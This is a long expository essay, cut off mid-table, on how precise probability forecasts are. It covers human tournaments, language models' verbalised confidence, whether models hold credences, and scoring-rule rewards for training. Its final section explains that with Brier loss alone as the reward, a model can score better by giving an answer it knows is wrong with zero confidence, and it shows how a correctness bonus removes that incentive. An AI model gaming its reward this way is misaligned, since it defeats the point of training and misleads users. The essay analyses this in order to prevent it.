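In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much forecasters' precision was worth by removing it. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers who, between 2011 and 2015, gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers could make their probabilities as precise as they liked.

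Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They compared each group's average Brier score on each question before and after this rounding. They treated the 380 questions as their sample, not the 888,328 forecasts, because forecasts on the same question are not independent. Seven categories match the number of steps in US intelligence guidelines for phrases such as "very likely". Three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that a claim is probably true.

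Rounding can make forecasts better or worse. With seven categories, a forecast of 2% is rounded to 7.1%. If events given 2% happen 2% of the time, this adds 0.0026 to the expected Brier loss. If they happen 8% of the time, it reduces the loss by 0.0035. An overconfident forecaster can therefore gain from rounding, and some people defend vague language for this reason.

The table gives the average percentage increase in Brier loss across questions, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

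| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

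The largest percentages make the effect of rounding look bigger than it is. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the loss is 0.0004. Rounding to seven categories raises it to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as much, but the increase is less than 0.005. A few questions like this can dominate an average, so the medians are a safer guide.

Most of the superforecasters' loss came from the ends of the scale. With seven equal categories, their scores worsened on average by 85.8% for forecasts in the outermost categories and by only 1.8% in the middle one. The US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 guidelines also have seven categories, but the outermost ones cover only probabilities within about five points of 0 or 100%. Using these categories reduces the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%, so the placement of a scale's boundaries can matter as much as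 their number.

Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Many of these forecasts were probably too extreme.

Rounding a cluster of forecasts from near zero to their category's midpoint of 7.1% could make them less accurate even if the differences between them carried no information. Friedman and colleagues tested this by replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its category instead of the midpoint. Their findings held, so the forecasters' finer distinctions did contain information.

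The volunteers also often rounded their forecasts. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts, and other multiples of five another 25%. The data don't show what the volunteers knew but rounded away before typing, so the measured losses may understate their knowledge.

Better forecasters tend to report finer probabilities. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which typical forecasters favoured multiples of ten while superforecasters favoured single percentage points. But writing 72% instead of 70% doesn't make a forecast better informed. After accounting for accuracy, training and effort, Friedman and colleagues found that how often a person gave forecasts that weren't multiples of ten didn't predict how much precision that person's forecasts could support.

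Rounding can also be a sign of uncertainty. In *Rounding Up* (McMahon, Petersen and Rholes, 2026), an experiment with more than 17,000 paid inflation forecasts, more complex conditions made people less certain and more likely to round. Perceived complexity explained 58% to 86% of the rounding. A reader can therefore reasonably suspect that a forecaster who writes "10%" is less sure than one who writes "12%", though either may just be following a habit.

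### Whether precision ever stops mattering

For each question, Friedman and colleagues also found the smallest number of categories at which the median loss was no longer statistically detectable. This number averaged 6.1 and was more than seven for 42% of the questions. They repeated the calculation for individuals, and the average for superforecasters was 11.3 categories. An hour's training in probability raised a forecaster's number by about 0.6, and working in a team raised it by about 0.5. Education and numeracy made no clear difference.

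Rounding ordinary forecasters' predictions to the nearest 10% causes no significant loss of accuracy, and neither does rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 5%. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis says he thinks the losses are real but too small to detect, and he rejects reading 11.3 as the number of distinctions a superforecaster can make.

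The arithmetic supports Lewis. If forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly, rounding to the nearest 5% adds about 0.0002 to the average Brier loss. For events with a chance near 20%, it would take roughly 3,000 independent events for the expected loss to equal one standard deviation of chance variation, and the tournament had 380 questions. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered more questions may have higher thresholds partly because more data makes smaller losses detectable.

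Lewis also argues that a superforecaster who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still lean the right way, so events given 43% happen slightly more often than those given 42%. Rounding would help only if beliefs came in a few fixed levels and everything in between were noise. Lewis finds this implausible, and so do I. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who leans towards 10% might sensibly say 12%, and rounding that answer would discard the lean.

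niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding as a test because it can improve a forecast by luck and because very coarse rounding moves everything to 50%. niplav's alternative is to add noise. The method converts each probability p to its *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that spreads out the probabilities near 0 and 1. It adds a random number drawn evenly from a range of width σ centred on zero, converts the result back to a probability, and computes the log score. The estimate of precision is the smallest σ that worsens the average score by 0.01, so a lower number is supposed to mean finer forecasts.

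niplav's estimates are 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for the website PredictionBook and 1.19 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Noise of width 1.19 can move a forecast of 50% to anywhere between about 36% and 64%.

However, these numbers don't measure what the forecasters knew. If x is a forecast's log-odds and y is the outcome, the log loss is

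ln(1 + eˣ) − yx.

The outcome appears only in the last term, and noise that averages zero leaves that term unchanged on average. The expected loss from the noise would therefore be the same if every outcome were reversed. For small σ, this loss is about σ²p(1 − p)/24, which is largest at 50%. The estimates therefore show how extreme the forecasts are. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have an estimate of about 0.98 and would look more precise than all four sources.

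A better test would be to randomly swap forecasts within a narrow band, say 70% to 75%, between events. If the average score got worse, the differences between those forecasts must have carried information.

### Stating how far a number might move

People often round probabilities to avoid implying more precision than they have. A forecaster who guesses that a famine has a 12% chance may say "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis objects that this discards information without making clear how uncertain the forecaster is. "About 10%" doesn't indicate whether the estimate could easily have been 9% or 40%, and anyone who uses the 10% in another calculation starts with a number a sixth too low.

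Lewis recommends giving the exact estimate along with its *resilience*, or how far it would likely move with more thought or better information. For example, a forecaster could say the chance is 12% but another five hours of work would probably move it by six points. Or they could say 12% and add that they are 95% sure a typical superforecaster's answer would lie between 0% and 45%.

This avoids some of the trouble with scoring intervals, because a questioner can observe how far an estimate moves after five more hours and score a prediction about the movement. But the forecaster has some control over the result and could stop at exactly six points to make the prediction come true. Asking about someone else's estimate removes that temptation.

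Lewis considers the reply that if a decision depends on whether the chance is 10% or 12%, the analysis is too fragile to trust. That may be a good reason to investigate further, but if nobody can, the decision maker still does better on average by using the unrounded estimate. Lewis accepts that the extra words aren't always worthwhile, and that someone going into town can just say they'll be back in a quarter of an hour or so.

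### Changing the scale for language models

The Good Judgment Project didn't vary its response scale, so we can't tell from its data how people would have answered on a different one. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, did vary the scale, in an experiment on language models. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model had to answer and then write, as a whole number, how confident it was that the answer was right. Researchers call a probability written out this way *verbalised confidence*.

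On a scale from 0 to 100, the models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of their reports were multiples of five, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it did the task. A value of 1 means the reported confidence captures all the available information. The table shows averages over the six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B.

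| Scale | Possible answers | Average efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 21 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 51 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.76 |

All seven models did significantly better on the scale from 0 to 20 than on the one from 0 to 100, even though they could have given equivalent answers on the longer scale by using multiples of five. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's answers were about as varied as a choice among seven equally common values on the shorter scale, compared with three on the longer one.

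Six options are too few, so the scale itself can limit how much information a report carries. With 101 options, the habit of writing round numbers seems to limit it more than the scale does. But Dai and Wang's measure can't show whether all 21 levels carry information, because it only splits the answers into high and low confidence at a single threshold.

Dai and Wang's work with unusual scales suggests that round answers aren't fully explained by coarse knowledge, such as that of a person who can't tell 70% from 72%. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five don't correspond to round probabilities. For example, 20 is just under halfway up. Only 7 of the 36 options are multiples of five, yet they made up 58% to 68% of the answers, so the numerals themselves evidently influenced the models' choices. The models also handled this scale badly, and one gave answers well outside the range 21%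 of the time.

The pattern is already present before a model produces a number. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Dai and Wang examined these probabilities in two models at the point where the model states its confidence. On the scale from 0 to 100, 92% and 94% of the probability on the most likely tokens went to multiples of five. On the scale from 0 to 20, the figures were 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang attribute the pattern to how often round numbers occur in the models' training text. That is plausible, but the token probabilities don't show where the preference came from.

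Sampling more randomly doesn't remove it either. At a common setting, 88% of GPT-5.2's answers to the general knowledge questions were still multiples of five.

### Recovering a finer number from the digits

If a model writes "95" but nearly wrote "85", its token probabilities contain a trace of the alternative. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use these traces to compute a finer number. For a two-digit confidence, they take

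10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit),

weighting each possible digit by its token probability. Suppose the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3 for the tens digit, and is certain to write 5 next. The result is 10 × 8.7 + 5 = 92.

The method treats the two digits as independent, though the second depends on the first. If the model would have followed an 8 with a 0, the correct average would be 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5. Standard interfaces give the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model actually wrote, so an exact calculation would need extra runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because the tens digit matters most.

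In a test of the method, Qwen3-32B classified texts and stated its confidence. On 872 film reviews, the model wrote only eight distinct confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Averaging over the digits produced 630 distinct values.

The finer values help a user who wants to discard doubtful answers. To reach 98% accuracy on the reviews, a user had to discard 39.7% of the answers with the written numbers, but only 28.1% with the averaged numbers. The next available cut-off for the written numbers discarded 23.6% and gave 97.9% accuracy.

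But most of the new values add little information. Across four datasets, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Calibration hardly changed. The digit probabilities contain some information that the written number omits, but the gain is far smaller than the increase from eight values to 630.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9. The answers clustered even more, mostly at 8 and 9, but were about as useful for deciding which classifications to discard. For this model, offering 101 options instead of ten brought no clear benefit.

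Clustering can also mislead researchers who compare methods. A common way to grade confidence is to plot accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measure the area under the curve. Many researchers join the points with straight lines, which credits a method with cut-offs it doesn't have. One method that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested runs the classification four times and uses the level of agreement as its confidence, so it has very few cut-offs. It ranked first of five methods when the points were joined with straight lines and last when they were joined with steps.

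### Labels, decimals and words

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared labelled categories with free decimals. In their main test, models answered trivia questions and chose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In another version, the models wrote any probability they liked. The published results allow a comparison for seven models on two sets of questions. (For an eighth, the main table repeats another model's figures.)

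Free decimals gave a worse Brier score in all 14 comparisons, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that they are unsuitable for reliable estimates of confidence. But in ten of the 14, the decimals distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. For the model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the Brier score on one set worsened from 0.157 to 0.202, while the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.782 to 0.806. In these ten cases, the decimals carried more information about which answers were right but were badly calibrated. A questioner with enough past results could correct the calibration and keep the information.

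Some of the labels' advantage may come from their upper limit. The top label counts as 95%, while a model writing decimals can report 100% and receive the full penalty when it is wrong. The two versions also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

When Yoon and colleagues removed the numerical ranges and kept only the words, the Brier score improved in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Ten phrases were evidently enough for what these models could convey. But the models used the same labels very differently. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two labels for more than 80% of its answers on one set. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which comes from the same base model but reasons at length before answering, used a wider range and was better calibrated.

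Words also cause problems if the writer and reader attach different numbers to them. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30%. The Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how consistently 19 language models translate between numbers and words. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word or phrase, then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. Even a perfectly consistent model must make some errors if it uses few phrases. If its phrases correspond to k evenly spaced values, the average error is at least 25/k points, because the values are 100/k points apart and a random number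 is on average a quarter of that distance from the nearest one.

GPT-5.5's answers covered 15 distinct values, so its smallest possible average error was about 1.7 points. Its actual average error was 4.5 points, so most of the error came from inconsistency rather than a shortage of phrases. If the starting number were the model's credence, an average error of 4.5 points would add at least 0.002 to the expected Brier loss. A calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts would lose slightly less than that by rounding to seven equal categories. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time.

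This experiment measures how closely a model can recover a number that it has itself put into words. It involves no events, so it can't measure how much the model knows. A human reader may recover the number less accurately. In surveys that Petridis and colleagues use for comparison, people took "possible" to mean about 37% on average, while the models put it at about 51%. The models also gave higher numbers than people did for "unlikely", so a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the number the model would have given.

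## Whether a language model has a probability to report

A truthful report has to match a belief. The forecaster with credence 1/√2 had one by stipulation, but a language model produces several numbers that could pass for its credence, and they often differ. Consider the question "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", an example from *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024). A researcher could look for the model's credence in four places:

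| Candidate | How to obtain it |
| --- | --- |
| Token probability | Read off the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the question many times and count the share of answers that say yes |
| Internal reading | Train a small separate predictor, called a *probe*, to extract a number from the model's internal activity |
| Verbalised confidence | Ask the model to write down how sure it is |

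### Adding up every way of saying yes

The simplest rule is to take the probability of the token "Yes" as the model's credence. But the model could also answer "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so Keeling and Street consider adding up the probabilities of these answers. The totals for "yes" and "no" still add up to less than one, because the model gives some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing the "yes" total by the sum of both totals fixes this, but it also ignores relevant answers such as "probably" and "unsure". If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

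The choice of rule can change what researchers conclude. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated the calibration error of the same models' token probabilities in two ways. Dividing by the total for all valid answers, instead of using the raw probability, changed the error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case it fell from 0.891 to 0.066. (Part of the average change came from an inconsistency in how they identified the model's answer. Without it, the average was 0.114.)

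Longer answers make the sum infinite. The model might write "Yes", "Yes, he did", "Yes, he did, in 1999" and so on without limit. The probability of each text is the product of its token probabilities, including the probability of the marker that ends the text. The model's implied probability of a yes is therefore

P(yes) = the sum of P(x) over all texts x that answer yes.

A program with a rule for deciding which texts count as a yes can approach this sum from below by listing texts and adding up the probabilities of those that qualify. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten tokens, so the program could never list more than a tiny fraction of them.

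Sampling is far quicker than listing texts, but it gives only a probable range rather than a guaranteed lower bound. If the true value is p, the share of yes answers among n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, this is 0.05 for 100 samples and 0.005 for 10,000, so each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many samples.

The result depends on how the researcher samples. A setting called *temperature* sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.4 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" rises to 0.69 at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero. *Top-p sampling* discards all but the most likely tokens, which can also make the answers look more consistent. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, since developers typically train models at that temperature.

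Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the share of yes answers match the model's credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film may answer yes every time someone asks. P(yes) is the probability that the model will write "yes", which can differ from its confidence that yes is correct.

### Probability lost to endless text

The sum covers only finished texts, and some text generators may never finish. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a generator that writes "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. Once it has written a "b", it writes only "b"s and never stops. It can therefore finish only texts made entirely of "a"s, and their probabilities add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. The remaining two thirds is the probability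 of an endless text, so the probabilities of finished texts form a semimeasure.

A generator that could stop at any step may still have a positive chance of never stopping. Suppose that after t symbols the chance of stopping is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12 and so on, so quickly that the generator finishes with a probability of only about 0.702. If the chance of stopping at step t is instead 1/(t + 1), the chance of still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so the generator finishes with probability one. In general, a generator finishes with probability one exactly when its chances of stopping at each step, given that it hasn't already stopped, have an infinite sum or one of them equals 1.

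Du and colleagues prove that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers, the design behind most current language models, stops writing with probability 1. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the chance of stopping at each step never falls below some positive number c. The chance of writing more than n tokens is therefore at most (1 − c)ⁿ. Top-p sampling can remove this guarantee because it may discard the end marker at every step.

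This result makes P(yes) easier to compute than the chance that a random program stops. The probabilities of all finished texts add up to one, so a program that lists texts can always calculate how much probability it has not yet counted. P(yes) is therefore computable, as long as the rule for sorting texts always gives an answer.

### Models with uncomputable totals

An *energy-based sequence model* gives each complete text a weight, and a text's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all texts. Lin and McCarthy (2022) show in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* that this total can be impossible to compute even when each text's weight is easy to compute.

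Their example gives each string of n binary digits a weight of 1/3ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so the weights add up to one. They then choose a computer program and give an extra weight k to any string that records a complete run of it. Checking such a record is easy, but the total weight is 1 + k if the program stops and 1 if it runs forever, so a general method for computing the total would determine which programs stop. With k = 1, the empty string has probability 1/6 if the program stops and 1/3 if it doesn't.

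Because k can be arbitrarily large, approximation doesn't help. Lin and McCarthy prove that no program, even a randomized one, can reliably estimate the total to within a fixed factor for every such model. Adding up weights in order of length approaches the total from below, but without a computable error bound. An answer's probability is one such total divided by another, so estimates of it can rise or fall as the program finds more weight, again with no computable error bound. Ordinary chat models avoid this problem because they calculate probabilities one token at a time, and those probabilities add up to one at every step.

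### How far the signals agree

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared token probabilities with written confidence in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On hard questions with ten options, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their written confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, written confidence |
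| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

All the models were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier sets of questions, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Sometimes there was no written confidence to compare. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of its answers on one task.

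Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on four-option questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedging phrases such as "I think", and then written percentages. They converted the hedging phrases to numbers using native speakers' judgements of what the phrases meant. The models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not statistically significant.

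Token probabilities were no longer better calibrated than hedging phrases when models with eight to twelve billion parameters had to answer without a list of options. Their calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedging phrases. For these answers, Terranova and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the words the model wrote. This measures how predictable one wording is, but a correct answer may have many wordings.

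A model's confidence signals also change with the task and the training. The calibration error of token probabilities was 0.28 when models had to add a hedging phrase to their answers and 0.11 when they only chose an option. Training models to follow instructions generally made token probabilities and agreement among samples better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of written confidence.

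Two signals can be equally well calibrated and still differ on individual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between token and written confidence across questions in four larger models.

They also trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in token confidence and 39% of the variation in written confidence. Given the internal activity, neither signal helped predict the other, so both seem to be partial readings of a richer internal state. But a probe learns to predict whatever number it is trained on, so its success doesn't show which number is the credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats probe outputs as estimates of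 how strongly the model's internal state supports a claim, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

If a number inside a model is its credence, it should influence the model's choices. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeating the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

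GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. An increase of 0.1 in its first-round token confidence lowered its chance of declining in the second round by about 12 percentage points, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant reference texts.

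This doesn't show that confidence affected whether the model declined, so the researchers intervened on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average over 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions reduced the rate of declining from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence between declining and answering, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

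The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the 67.1% is weaker evidence about belief than it appears. Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any answer. Shifting probability from declining to answering is therefore almost the same as declining less often. The researchers also selected the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of declining, so the intervention may have changed the model's willingness to decline as well as its confidence in the answer. Repeating the experiment with a difference calculated from questions that had no option to decline would help separate these two effects.

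In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had similar standardised effects on whether it answered, 1.09 and 1.03. But it didn't apply the rule exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one.

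Written confidence was worse than token confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But it also helped to predict when all four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. A written number can therefore contain information about a model's behaviour that its token probabilities don't.

### The dispute over attributing credences

Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. *Mentalists* think it is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, while *behaviourists* think it is a way of summarising consistent choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually do so literally and in the mentalist sense. In 2024 they judged it plausible that language models have such credences but found the evidence inconclusive.

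One argument that language models have beliefs is that beliefs would explain abilities such as finding a route through a space described in text. Keeling and Street reply that a model might instead do this by picking up statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, but that doesn't establish belief either, because if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could use those to make the same predictions.

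Another objection to relying on a model's written confidence is that the model draws its words at random. Even if it has a credence, chance determines whether the written answer matches it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer evidence on the other side. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number for each case could explain all 16 answers. For decisions, their formula was

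log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the hidden number,

with b positive, so that a stronger belief always made action more likely.

For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from one group of answers could be used to rank the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers did not detectably improve the results. In the best models, one written probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This answers the objection about randomness well, since a report can contain some random error and still be a good measurement.

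A sceptic can point to Freedman and Toni's finding, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), that the credences models report break basic laws of probability. The paper also cites Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who think that attributing a belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report isn't enough. Smolin and Wilder reply that people's stated probabilities also break the laws of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports that probe-based probabilities are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustments to become so.

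Smolin and Wilder tested coherence by presenting the same decision in different ways. An agent that minimises expected loss should act when its credence exceeds one third, whether it is given that threshold directly, a missed case is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, or acting is a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the choice was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency.

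Another question is what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which passage came before. The same model can therefore hold different credences in different conversations, much as a person's credence can change with further thought.

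These results make a good case for behaviourist credences in the most capable models, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. They don't settle the mentalist question, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues give more direct evidence about internal causes, but they showed two partly separate signals where Smolin and Wilder needed only one number. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, since Smolin and Wilder mostly asked about facts in the world, while Kumaran and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be right.

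### What an honest report could match

Suppose a model writes that an event is 80% likely, but answers yes in 60% of samples when asked whether the event will happen. It will pay up to 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and events it rates 80% likely happen 70% of the time. Whether the report is honest depends on which of these numbers it is supposed to match.

A questioner could require the report to match an internal quantity, such as P(yes) at a temperature of 1 or the output of a particular probe. Anyone with access to the model could then check the report, and the 80% above would fail if the chosen quantity were P(yes). But the questioner has to choose the quantity, the wording of the question and the sampling settings. Current evidence doesn't establish any one choice as the model's belief, so a model could fail this test simply because the questioner chose the wrong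 quantity.

Requiring a report to be consistent with the model's choices sets a standard that can be applied without looking inside the model. The 80% report passes because it matches the price the model will pay. This is the most useful standard for capable models, whose written probabilities predict their decisions well. It works less well for models that choose differently when the same decision is described as a bet. The questioner should compare reports and choices from the same conversation. A consistent mismatch isn't necessarily dishonest, since an agent that dislikes risk may refuse a bet that its credence favours.

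The questioner could also ignore belief and require only accuracy, which can be checked from the reports and the outcomes alone. The 80% report then fails because it is ten points too high. This standard applies even if language models have no credences, but a model could meet it by imitating a well-calibrated person, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A model that faithfully reported a mistaken belief would also fail. That may not matter to someone who only needs good forecasts, but "accurate" is then a better word than "honest".

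## Training language models with scoring-rule rewards

A developer can train a language model to give well-scored reports more often, even though a questioner can't pay it for them. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a formula gives each answer a number called its *reward*, and the training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A scoring rule can serve as the formula. If the reward is minus the Brier loss, the reports closest to the true chance have the highest average reward, and nobody has to know that chance.

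In an example from *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a model assigns probabilities to several options and draws one at random. If the drawn option had a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.3 when the option is right and −0.7 when it is wrong. Averaged over the draws, the resulting update is exactly half the gradient descent step on the summed Brier score. Training therefore requires checking only whether the drawn option is right, without identifying the right option when it is wrong.

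Developers more often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A language model that answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right chooses the event it is forecasting, unlike someone forecasting rain. This makes the Brier loss dangerous as the only reward, because the model can reduce its loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, but 0 for a nonsense answer given with a confidence of 0.

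Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 for a correct answer. If q is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, the probability it actually assigns to the answer being right. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also earns more by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

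The log score breaks this second property. With a bonus of 1 for a correct answer and honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier loss alone | Bonus minus Brier loss | Bonus minus log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

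Under the log version, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would score better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that the bonus must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra loss from reporting p when the answer is right rather than wrong. For the Brier score this is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

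### What the combined reward achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in it.

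The table compares this model with others on HotpotQA questions that kept both paragraphs and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Damani and colleagues calculated calibration error after grouping answers into ten confidence bands.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
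| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
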